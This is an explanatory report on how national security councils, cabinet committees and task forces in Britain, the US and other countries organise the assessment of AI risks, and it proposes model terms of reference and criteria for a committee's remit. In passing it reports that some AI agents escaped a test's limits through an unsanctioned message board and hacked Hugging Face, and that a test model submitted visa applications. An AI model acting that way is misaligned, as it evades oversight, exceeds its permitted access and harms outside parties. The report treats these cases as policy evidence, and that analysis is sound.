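# How National Security Councils and Their Sub-committees Assess Risks from AI and Other Emerging Technologies

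## What a national security council does and why emerging technology is hard for it

A national security council is a group of senior ministers or officials, usually under the head of government or head of state, that decides on security matters involving more than one ministry. Suppose a company tied to a hostile state offers to buy a port. The finance, transport, foreign and defence ministries all have a stake and may well disagree, so someone has to decide for the whole government. Countries give the body different names. New Zealand's is the Cabinet Foreign Policy and National Security Committee (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Cabinet Committees*, 2026). In the United States, "NSC" can mean the decision-making body that a 1947 law created, the staff who serve it, or the whole process by which the White House settles questions between agencies (Congressional Research Service,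 2017).

A cabinet deals with everything a government does, including schools and taxes, while a council deals only with security and can give each item more time. An intelligence agency collects and analyses information, much of it secret, and reports what it believes to be happening, while the council chooses what to do about it. American rules keep these roles separate by having the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA attend council meetings as advisers without a vote. A regulator has legal powers over particular firms and can inspect, license or fine them. A council generally has no such powers, so it works through ministers, who can use the powers and budgets of their own departments or ask the legislature for new ones. This reliance on ministers matters when the council has to assess something that belongs to a private company.

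### The British pattern

In Britain the council is a committee of the cabinet. Cabinet committees reduce the full cabinet's workload by letting a smaller group of ministers make decisions that bind the whole government. According to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*, the prime minister decides who sits on each committee and writes its terms of reference, which state its purpose.

In May 2026, two months before Andy Burnham's government took office, eight ministers sat on the council, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2026). The prime minister chaired it, and the other members were the deputy prime minister, the finance, foreign, home and defence ministers, the attorney general and the minister who ran the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Its remit included defence, resilience (the country's ability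 to withstand shocks and recover from them), trade and development. One sub-committee handled nuclear deterrence and nuclear security, and another, with ten ministers, oversaw resilience. A separate committee, known as COBR, meets in emergencies. The technology secretary sat on the resilience sub-committee but not on the main council. However, ministers can be invited to any meeting when the agenda requires it.

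Officials below the council do most of the work. According to the government's page, *National Security Council*, the permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head the ministries, meet as a group under the National Security Adviser, who is also secretary to the council. Darren Jones, who ran the Cabinet Office at the time, told MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the cabinet holds ultimate responsibility, the council discusses strategy, the officials' group sees to implementation, and departments deliver (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The council met about once a month and kept its minutes private.

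When the chair of that committee asked who would hold departments to account, Jones said the council and the leaders of its sub-committees would. This accountability is fairly weak, since many of the ministers who sit on these bodies run the departments in question. The centre has more influence through money. For the 2025 spending review, which sets departments' budgets, the council's secretariat put together a joint national security bid, whereas previously each department had submitted its own.

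A prime minister can also abolish the council. Liz Truss did so in 2022 and set up a larger Foreign Policy and Security Committee, according to a 2024 article in the Isle of Wight County Press. The council later returned, and the Institute for Government lists it among the committees that Keir Starmer's government kept from its predecessors.

### The American pattern

The American council advises the president, who makes the decisions. Congress created it by statute, so a president cannot abolish it but can decide how much to use it. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum issued on 20 January, sets out its structure. It lists eleven members, including the president, the vice president, the attorney general and the secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense and Energy. The Secretary of Commerce and the president's science adviser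 are not members, although the National Security Adviser may invite any senior official to attend.

Three levels of committee sit below the council, and an issue normally moves up through them. Suppose a company's new AI model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids. A Policy Coordination Committee, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the council's staff, would analyse the problem and draft options. The Deputies Committee, made up mainly of the departments' deputy heads, would check that the analysis was good enough to support a decision, and would later monitor whether departments had done what they agreed. The Principals Committee, made up of department heads, would vote on the options. It can settle the issue if every voting member backs the same option or formally abstains, and nobody insists that the president must consider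 it. A single formal objection to the option, or to settling the issue without the president, sends it to the full council. An executive secretary records what the committee decided, what it left undecided and which department must act.

That voting rule lets any department hold up a decision. This helps when one department has spotted a danger the others missed, but it slows the response to a danger that is still developing.

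The memorandum shows where an AI question should go in Washington, but it is poor evidence of where such questions actually go. Slattery, Pamuk and Landay (2026), in *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, reported for Reuters that the council had played a diminished role since Donald Trump returned to office and purged its staff, and that most of the remaining staff had no part in key decisions. They also saw signs that it might regain some influence, as aides to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting National Security Adviser, moved into senior jobs there. Rubio formally became National Security Adviser in September, according to Curtis (2026), in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*, so one person heads a department and chairs the committee that settles disputes between departments.

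### Threats, hazards and the terms for AI

Officials at every layer use four terms that are easy to mix up. A *threat* is a person or group with the intent and the means to do harm. A *hazard* is a source of harm with no intent behind it, such as a storm or a worn-out cable. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat or hazard cause damage. *Risk* combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be.

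For a hospital that keeps its patient records on an old server in the basement, a criminal gang that locks up hospital data for ransom is a threat, and a nearby river is a hazard. The server's outdated software and its basement location are vulnerabilities. The risk combines the chance of losing the records over a given period, such as the next year, with the consequences for patients. Moving the server upstairs would reduce the risk from flooding but not the risk from the gang.

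*Emerging technology* is technology whose capabilities, uses or reach are still changing too fast for anyone to describe its effects with much confidence. It can change any of the other terms. If cheap AI tools let the gang attack a thousand hospitals instead of ten, the risk to this hospital rises even though nothing in the basement has changed.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person approving each step. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them.

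An incident from July 2026 shows that AI doesn't fit neatly into the older terms. Several of OpenAI's agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the case with the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). If nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, it looks like a hazard. But it also resembles a deliberate attack, because the agents found a way past a barrier and Hugging Face needed the same defences as it would against a human intruder. Officials who plan for hostile states and officials who plan for accidents could each reasonably assume that the other team was responsible for it. Whether the episode counts as loss of control depends on how easily people could stop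 the agents once they noticed, which is the second half of the definition.

### Why AI strains the machinery

Much of a security council's traditional business concerns things that governments own, such as submarines, or that their intelligence agencies can watch. Frontier AI models are different because private companies build them, run the first tests on them and usually see the failures first. On the last Saturday of November 2026, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and pressed both on what their own research was showing, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The companies may answer such questions candidly, but they also have products to sell and competitors to worry about, and a council has few ways to tell a full answer from a partial one. Onwurah raised the same problem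 in her letter, asking what reporting requirements cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments from the companies are still enough.

Governments can build their own expertise. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, has over a hundred technical experts. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared its task with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, a number Narayan conceded was far too small. The comparison understates today's difficulty, because a factory inspector could walk into a mill and see the machines.

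The speed of change is a separate difficulty. Burnham told MPs in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from closer attention, since victims can only report attacks they notice. Even if the true increase was much smaller, a paper that officials wrote in October would have misled ministers who read it in December, and a council that meets monthly works to roughly that timetable. Budgets change far more slowly. Jones expected the 2027 spending review to settle day-to-day budgets from 2029–30, which is several generations of AI models away.

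The gap could widen. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in late November that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The Institute said it is highly uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. Assessments will go out of date faster as development gets closer to that point.

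AI also spans civil and military work, which governments handle separately, so no ministry is its natural owner. A model that helps a hospital's engineers find security flaws in their software will also help an intruder find them, and armed forces want that skill for both defence and attack. In the British list of May 2026, technology had its own committee, separate from the council, and the technology secretary sat on that committee but not on the council. At the January hearing, the chair of the joint committee said that members had hoped to see the technology department there, and asked Jones how central it would be to the security strategy. Jones called it important but said little more. Burnham's government has since given the minister for AI a seat at the cabinet table and announced a cabinet committee for AI. AI is also harder to keep out of the wrong hands than most military equipment,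 because developers release increasingly capable models openly, as Narayan pointed out, and a country cannot stop them at its border when anyone can download them.

Emerging technologies also have little history from which to estimate risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river levels, but the record for the gravest AI risks covers only a few years and contains almost no events. Such a short record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event strikes at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which drops below 5 per cent only once λT passes about 3. A hundred years without a breached flood wall therefore make any rate above 3 per cent a year implausible, while three years without an AI catastrophe make only rates above about one a year implausible.

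The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, and each new model undermines that assumption. The AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have significant limitations and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Good behaviour from today's models is thus weak evidence about the next ones. A committee has to rely on tests, reasoning about how a failure could unfold, and expert judgement. The Institute told Burnham that it believes capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that it remains "highly uncertain". Ministers have to use such uncertain advice to decide what to spend and whom to constrain.

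### The review cycle

Whatever form the committee takes, its work on a technology can follow a cycle of seven steps. It first decides which technology, harms and period to review. It scans for early signs of change, then gathers evidence on the serious ones from testers, intelligence agencies and technology companies. It scores each risk for likelihood and impact, and states how confident it is in the evidence. It assigns each risk to a lead department, which is then responsible for it. It prepares by rehearsing incidents and agreeing in advance which events will require it to meet or act. Later it checks whether its judgements were right and whether departments did what they had promised, and uses the results to plan the next review. A government can repeat this cycle at a steady pace for floods or earthquakes, but with AI, the committee may have to gather new evidence after a model release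 or serious incident before it has finished assigning the risks from the last round.

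## Choosing the form of the body: sub-committee, cabinet committee, task force or coordination group

Before starting that cycle, a government has to decide which body will run it. Four forms are common. A standing sub-committee belongs to the national security council and takes over part of its work. A cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the head of government, works alongside the council. A task force is a small group with a short deadline and, usually, a leader's personal backing. In a coordination group, officials try to get their agencies to handle a technology the same way. The table gives the typical case of each, though real bodies often combine forms.

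| | Council sub-committee | Leader's cabinet committee | Task force | Coordination group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senior minister, sometimes the leader | Head of government | Trusted official, minister or outside expert | One or two senior officials |
| Members | Ministers with a stake in security | Ministers from security, economic and social departments | A handful of named people | Agencies' technical or policy leads |
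| Powers | Decides or recommends within the council's remit | Decides for the whole government | Whatever the leader lends it | Agrees common practice, but cannot overrule a ministry |
| Secretariat | The council's permanent staff | The cabinet's permanent staff | Often staff on loan | Members' own agencies |
| Lifespan | Until the leader ends it | Until the leader ends it or loses interest | Months | Years on paper, but no longer than the directive behind it |
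| Secret material | Routine | Available to ministers, harder for their advisers | Depends on members' clearances | Routine if members come from security agencies |
| Example | Britain's resilience sub-committee | Britain's AI Cabinet Committee | America's Super Intelligence Force | America's AI National Security Coordination Group |

The difference in powers matters most in a cabinet system. A decision by a British cabinet committee binds every department, while a task force can only advise or persuade. In the United States the president decides, so all four forms depend on how much the president listens to the body and on the powers its members already hold in their own agencies.

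A committee's secretariat may matter nearly as much as its membership. The Institute for Government has collected former ministers' views of cabinet committees, and many are scathing. John Healey, a Treasury minister under Tony Blair, recalled very few committees that made decisions that had not essentially been prepared in advance. These are recollections, mostly from domestic policy, and a security council facing a new crisis may well work differently. But if Healey is even partly right, the officials who draft the papers on AI shape the outcome before ministers meet.

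### Britain moves AI to the centre

Burnham's government reorganised the ministries on 21 July 2026, soon after taking office. It scrapped the technology ministry and moved AI policy and engagement with the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Science and innovation went to the business department and online safety to the culture ministry. The reorganisation also ended the post of technology secretary, whose holder had sat on the council's resilience sub-committee.

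At the same time, the government created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet and put the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, in charge of it. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that this followed a 2024 recommendation by an Institute for Government commission. The office brings together 10 Downing Street, a new "No.10 North" and the core of the Cabinet Office. It also contains the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, with support from a prime ministerial adviser on AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

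Three days later the government named the Taskforce's leaders. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser known for his part in the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, became chair. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* sets out tangled reporting lines. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, while Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and Romeo, and it sits with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Only Burnham could clearly settle a disagreement between Vallance and Narayan about a risk.

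Despite its name, the Taskforce has no announced end date. It carries out the government's AI strategy, and its stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. Security was a minor theme at its launch, but responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved into the same office, and the Taskforce's work has since widened. In September Jade Leung stepped down as the prime minister's adviser on AI and became the Taskforce's security adviser and vice-chair of the Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course. By October the government was examining how to protect essential services from loss of control, with the Taskforce leading the wider work, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

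None of this gave ministers a place to take collective decisions about AI. On 30 November, Burnham announced one, the AI Cabinet Committee. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham would chair it and that its purpose was to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. As of early December, the government had not published the committee's other members, its terms of reference or its relation to the National Security Council. The Cabinet Office list of committees, updated on 23 September, predates the announcement.

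The missing relation to the council is the most serious of these gaps. Suppose the AI Security Institute finds that a model due for release next week can take over a hospital's network without help. The finding could go to the council because it concerns national security, to the resilience sub-committee because it concerns hospitals' ability to cope, or to the AI committee because it concerns AI. Officials would have a week to act, so they would need to know where to send the paper. Burnham chairs both the council and the AI committee, so he can settle a dispute between them, but only once somebody has noticed it.

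The ministers have limited powers over the company, whichever body receives the paper. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the Institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

### America replaces a coordination group with a task force

The American government did almost the opposite and started with technical officials. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, gave eleven agencies 45 days to form an AI National Security Coordination Group. Its members were the agencies' chief AI officers, who manage each agency's own use of AI. The agencies were the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the budget office, the Office of the Director of National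 Intelligence and four intelligence agencies. The chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office co-chaired the group.

The group's job was to harmonise how agencies developed, bought, used and tested AI on national security systems, the networks that carry military and intelligence work. It could draw up common training, advise on data sharing and look for ways to buy AI faster. A committee under it dealt with hiring. The group had to report to the National Security Adviser every year for at least five years on how well agencies' AI systems worked together.

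That work was useful but narrow, because the group looked at the government's own use of AI. Elsewhere, the memorandum assigned the testing of companies' frontier models to the Commerce Department and other agencies. A group of this kind can stop the Navy and the CIA from buying incompatible systems, and its members understand the technology better than most ministers do, but it has no authority to decide whether a private company's model is too dangerous to release. The Trump administration has since rescinded the memorandum, so the group, which was due to report for at least five years, lost its basis after little more than two years.

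Officials still coordinate elsewhere. Executive Gov reported that Trump signed a memorandum re-establishing the Committee on National Security Systems, which deals with the cybersecurity of those same networks. He chose a task force, however, for AI as a whole.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. He said it would coordinate government efforts so that America led in AI, and that it would protect Americans, but he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The name is misleading because researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that far exceeds human ability. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate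 US AI Policy*, so the Force deals with AI in general, including systems already in use.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that the Force would have 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities and report on them. That period began on 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It therefore ends on 12 February 2027.

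At that meeting the Force set up protocols, a risk study and committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The president's science advisers took on the risk study. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the leaders split the other work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, would run a working group on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Michael would build a system for companies to report problems to the government. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

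The accord is a pledge that Trump and the heads of six companies made in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it, and it included no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published the Force's latest output, a set of deadlines agreed with the companies. Under these pledges, which remain voluntary, by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

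Getting six competitors to agree to dates within two months is an achievement for a body with no clear legal powers. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Force's term ends twelve days after the last company deadline, possibly before any auditor has found anything. Unless Trump extends the term or names a successor, nobody will have an obvious duty to read the audits and act on them.

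The Force also fits awkwardly among the older national security bodies. Clayton has only an advisory seat on the National Security Council, but as chair of the Force he helps make AI policy while his agencies assess the threats from AI. This gives the Force excellent access to secret material, but an analyst in those agencies who doubts one of the Force's decisions works for its chair.

### Building on an existing council

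Germany, Japan and Canada strengthened their general security institutions, an approach that may suit a country that does not want a separate body for each new technology.

Germany set up its National Security Council in 2025. The chancellor chairs it, and its staff work in the chancellery. It replaced the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee best known for its decisions on arms exports, and covers internal, external, economic and digital security. The same ministers can therefore consider AI risks alongside cable cuts and hostile takeovers, but they must divide their time among many issues.

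Japan added an economic division to its National Security Secretariat, which supports a council of ministers, in April 2020. The division includes officials seconded from several ministries and works on subjects such as sensitive technology and supply chains. If ministers mostly decide on what officials put in front of them, as Healey suggested, this is a cheap and sensible reform. A permanent division can also build up knowledge across changes of prime minister. But it cannot make ministers take an interest, and an official who finds an urgent AI risk still needs a committee with time to hear about it.

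Canada has combined the two approaches. Its National Security Council and Incident Response Group are two of its nine cabinet committees, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). The Privy Council Office (2026), which supports the prime minister and cabinet, has a secretariat for the council under its own assistant secretary. A government with such a structure could add a sub-committee on emerging technology and staff it from the first day.

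### A leader's authority and a leader's time

A leader who chairs the body can settle disputes between departments. If the finance ministry wants a new data centre and the interior ministry fears that a hostile state will steal the models inside it, the prime minister can make a decision that both must accept. Departments also send their senior people and better papers to meetings the leader will attend.

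Senior ministers already have many such meetings to attend. In May 2026 Starmer chaired or co-chaired seven committees and sub-committees, according to the Institute for Government. The obvious ministers to chair in his place had no more time. The finance minister sat on ten, and Darren Jones sat on eleven and chaired four of them, including the resilience sub-committee. A committee with such a busy chair may have considerable formal power but discuss AI for only forty minutes every other month.

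In November, a House of Lords committee called for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a chief resilience officer at the top rank of the civil service, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The same arrangement could work for AI, since a minister with no other job would have time to read the test results and visit the testers. The objection is that big departments can ignore a minister who has neither a large budget nor influence with the leader.

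A better arrangement is for the leader to chair the meetings that settle disputes, perhaps four a year, and for a deputy with real authority to chair the rest and be able to call a meeting at a day's notice. In the Cabinet Office list for May 2026, five British committees had a deputy chair, but the National Security Council and both of its sub-committees did not. That is a strange omission for a fast-moving risk, because the prime minister may be travelling when the evidence arrives.

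Ministers can also decide without meeting. In many British committees, one minister "writes round" to ask the others to agree by letter. This is quick for a minor decision, but much less suitable for a disputed judgement about a secret test result, which ministers need to question and officials cannot circulate freely.

### Speed and durability

Task forces are fast. The Super Intelligence Force met 11 days after Trump announced it and had dates from six companies within 60 days. NSM-25 gave its coordination group 45 days to form and a year to write its first joint report. A government that needs a plan before the next generation of models arrives has good reason to prefer a task force.

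Durability matters because most of the work of assessing a risk comes after the first report, when someone has to check whether departments did what they promised and whether last year's estimate was right. British experience suggests that placing a body under the National Security Council does not guarantee that it will last. In 2019, Boris Johnson's government dropped the council's sub-committee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, whose subjects included pandemics. The council itself then did not meet for several months in early 2020, as COVID-19 spread, while ministers used other committees to run the response.

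The episode shows that a leader can stop using the standing bodies for long-term risk without having to announce it, and that a crisis draws ministers away from everything else on the council's agenda. An AI sub-committee would face the same pressure during a war or a financial crash. Nobody can show that the sub-committee would have saved lives, because ministers had known about pandemic risk for years while it existed and the preparations still fell short. The gap in meetings also doesn't mean that the government was ignoring the virus.

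The list of committees has kept changing since. The Institute for Government has described the council as having three sub-committees, including one on Ukraine, but its count for May 2026 includes only those on nuclear matters and resilience. The committees covering technology have changed even more. Starmer replaced the Science and Technology Committee with a Digital and Technology Committee in November 2025, and Burnham announced the AI Cabinet Committee a year later. Some of these changes were probably improvements. But each time, somebody had to work out which unfinished decisions to pass to the next committee, and a risk that no minister found urgent could easily be left off its agenda.

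Outsiders often learn about such changes late. The British government published no list of committees between November 2020 and October 2021, despite reports that it had created new committees. Starmer's government took three months to publish its first list.

A law would make a body harder to abolish, but it cannot make a leader use that body, as the US National Security Council's diminished role under Trump shows. A permanent secretariat is the more practical protection. A task force can start the work while officials prepare a standing sub-committee to take over its staff, files and unfinished actions. The task force's charter should set the date of that transfer, because a task force in its last month has little reason to plan for its replacement.

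### Promoting AI and judging its risks

Both governments have set up bodies that combine promoting AI with safety or security work. Britain's Taskforce is to spread AI through the public sector and drive growth, and it also has a role in security. The AI Cabinet Committee's stated purpose covers both opportunity and safety. The Super Intelligence Force is to keep America ahead and protect the public.

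There are sensible reasons for this. The same few people understand both subjects. Ministers have to weigh benefits against dangers somewhere, and a committee that hears only about dangers will tend to recommend caution regardless of the benefits lost. Even excellent warnings from a body devoted purely to risk can go unread by people with money or power.

A body that both promotes AI and assesses its risks may neglect the second job, because promotion produces visible results while prevented accidents get no publicity. Burnham's government named the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for its AI Taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce had one aim, to get vaccines to the public quickly, and a separate regulator judged whether each vaccine was safe. An AI body on the same pattern will measure its success by hospitals using AI and companies building data centres. An official who recommends delaying a popular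 system will also be arguing against colleagues in the same body, who may write the official's next appraisal.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expected the American task force to let the industry lead on safety, probably through a self-regulatory organisation. Companies in such a body set and police their own rules, and Clayton oversaw a financial version as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thought the model could work, but warned that nobody would trust the six companies if they alone defined safety and chose who judged it. He wanted a national laboratory or similar centre to help decide what to measure, and a government overseer to hear complaints from outside groups.

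His point about companies applies to governments too. Somebody must make the final choice between benefit and risk, and one committee can do that, but it should not also write the risk assessment. The testers should send their findings directly to ministers, and the officials who want to promote AI should make their case in a separate paper.

Burnham came close to this in November, when he asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter to him about the growing dangers. Once the letter was public, no department could quietly soften it. But another prime minister could choose to keep such a letter private. The Institute also sits in the same office as the Taskforce, and Leung holds posts in both, which helps the Taskforce understand the tests. Nothing suggests that anyone has interfered with the Institute's results, but a written rule would protect the Institute if someone tried.

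### Terms of reference

British terms of reference are very short. Those published for the council's resilience sub-committee read, in full, "To oversee implementation and delivery of resilience matters." A reader cannot tell whether the sub-committee can overrule a department, how often it meets or what happens if the chair is away. New Zealand keeps people better informed. Its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists the terms and members of all cabinet committees in a single public circular, which it sends to every minister and the chief executives of government agencies. It issued an update four days after a ministerial change in August 2026.

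A committee on AI risk needs a written mandate longer than one sentence, though two pages should be enough. The wording below would cover the problems described above, and a government could adapt it to any of the four forms.

| Clause | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The committee judges the national security risks of AI and decides how the government will respond. Another body leads on promoting AI. |
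| Powers | Its decisions bind all departments. It refers proposals for new laws or large sums of money to the cabinet. |
| Relation to the council | It reports to the National Security Council. If both could take a paper, the National Security Adviser chooses within one working day. |
| Chair | The head of government chairs. A named deputy can call a meeting and take urgent decisions when the head of government is unavailable. |
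| Members | Ministers belong by virtue of their office. When a ministry closes, its seat passes to whoever takes over its work on AI. |
| Meetings | The committee meets at least every six weeks. If it misses two meetings in a row, the secretariat informs the legislature's security committee. |
| Secretariat | Permanent officials record each decision, the department that must act and the date by which it must do so. |
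| Secret material | All members, and at least two technical advisers, hold the clearances that the committee's papers require. |
| Independent advice | The government's AI testers send their assessments directly to every member. No department may edit them. |
| Lifespan | The committee ends after three years unless the head of government renews it. Before it closes, the chair names who will take over each unfinished action. |
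| Publication | The government publishes these terms and the list of members, and updates them within two weeks of any change. |

Leaders are likely to resist the clause on meetings because it would make neglect visible. They could still break it, but the legislature would see them do so, which would have been awkward in early 2020.

The clause on technical advisers is easy to overlook. Ministers may read an intelligence report about a stolen AI model but be unable to judge what a thief could do with it. If the only people who could explain this lack clearance, the committee can't tell how serious the theft is. Security vetting can take months, so the secretariat should start it before the first meeting.

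A task force should last much less than three years, but requiring it to name a successor is even more important. Under that requirement, the Super Intelligence Force would have to decide before 12 February who will receive the auditors' findings and who will call the companies if the findings are bad.

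## Setting the remit: which AI risks are matters of national security

Under the model terms of reference above, the committee judges the national security risks of AI, but the terms don't specify which risks those are. Almost any AI problem can be presented as one. For example, a faulty chatbot in a benefits office lowers people's trust in the state, and that trust matters in a war. A committee that accepts this kind of reasoning will soon have far more subjects than it has time to assess. But it may miss a danger that nobody else is watching if it considers only what its members already understand, such as hacking.

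### Five questions

When someone proposes a risk, the secretariat can ask five questions about it.

1. **Scale.** Could it plausibly kill many people, stop an essential service across a region, or badly weaken the government's ability to act?
2. **Hostile actor or loss of control.** Could a hostile state, terrorists or criminals cause it, or AI systems that people cannot readily correct or stop?
3. **Several ministries.** Would three or more ministries have to act?
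4. **Secret information.** Does the committee need intelligence, or technical details too dangerous to publish, in order to understand it?
5. **No adequate regulator.** Do existing regulators lack the powers, expertise or access to handle it?

A workable rule is to take up a risk if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least three of the other four. A government could reasonably choose a different threshold, but it should do so before considering any particular case, or ministers will be tempted to pick the threshold that gives the answer they want.

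The first question is how bad the outcome could be. Officials assess likelihood later, when they score the risk, although there must be some credible route to the harm. The question applies to the risk as a whole, not to a single incident. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) reports that the first case before America's Super Intelligence Force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incident belongs in the remit because it is evidence about whether people can keep AI systems under control, even though a few visa applications do not threaten anyone's survival.

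### Four cases

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Help with biological weapons | Biased hiring software | Dependence on foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for essential services, rarely elsewhere |
| Hostile actor or loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the supplier or its government could turn hostile |
| Several ministries | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Secret information | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
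| No adequate regulator | Partly | Yes | No | Usually |
| Decision | Take up | Take up | Refer to regulators | Take up for essential services only |

*Cyberattack on infrastructure* is the easiest case. A water regulator may be able to make a company fix its software, but it cannot see what tools the attackers have or warn electricity grid operators that they are next. Even the centre of government may not know how many attacks there are. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, and that the law behind American sharing of cyber information was due to expire the next month.

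*Help with biological weapons* involves even more of the government. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) examines where an attack could be prevented: in general AI models, specialised biological AI tools, biological data, laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order. It also covers detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it. No single ministry covers all of that. A laboratory inspector, for example, has no authority over a chatbot that explains how to use the pathogens stored there.

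Biased hiring software could shut a whole group of people out of work if thousands of employers used the same program. But equality law, data protection law and the courts exist for such cases, and a security committee would probably make things worse, because it works in secret and a rejected applicant needs to see the evidence. The software would become a matter of national security if it screened army recruits and a foreign intelligence service had tampered with it.

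*Dependence on foreign models* creates two separate risks. A hospital that uses a model over the internet depends on the supplier, and on the supplier's government, to keep the service running. A hospital that downloads a model avoids that problem but may have no way of finding a hidden flaw in it. Even a friendly government could interrupt an online service. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the American administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a similar order could cut off customers in allied countries. The committee should therefore examine dependence in hospitals, power companies and the armed forces, but not in businesses such as marketing agencies.

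A model's country of origin alone is a poor guide to whether it deserves attention. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told Onwurah that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", and instructed the AI Security Institute to test models from any country.

The test's least comfortable result is that it excludes mass unemployment. If AI eliminated millions of office jobs in two years, the disruption could weaken a government as much as a cyberattack would. It would involve many ministries, and no regulator could handle it. It fails the test because it requires no hostile actor, loss of control or secret information. Excluding it seems right to me only if the cabinet gives it to a strong economic committee.

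### The remits that governments have chosen

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to strengthen government networks, help rural hospitals and local utilities obtain cyber defences, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. It also aims to protect American intellectual property from foreign theft. It creates a category of "covered frontier model" for closer attention, based on secret tests of how well a model can hack. It rules out any mandatory licence.

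This narrow focus is practical because officials can measure hacking ability fairly directly and the agencies involved already know the subject. The order also covers some other dangers incidentally, since a general model that is very good at hacking may well be good at biology too. However, it would miss a specialised tool that could design a biological virus but could not hack.

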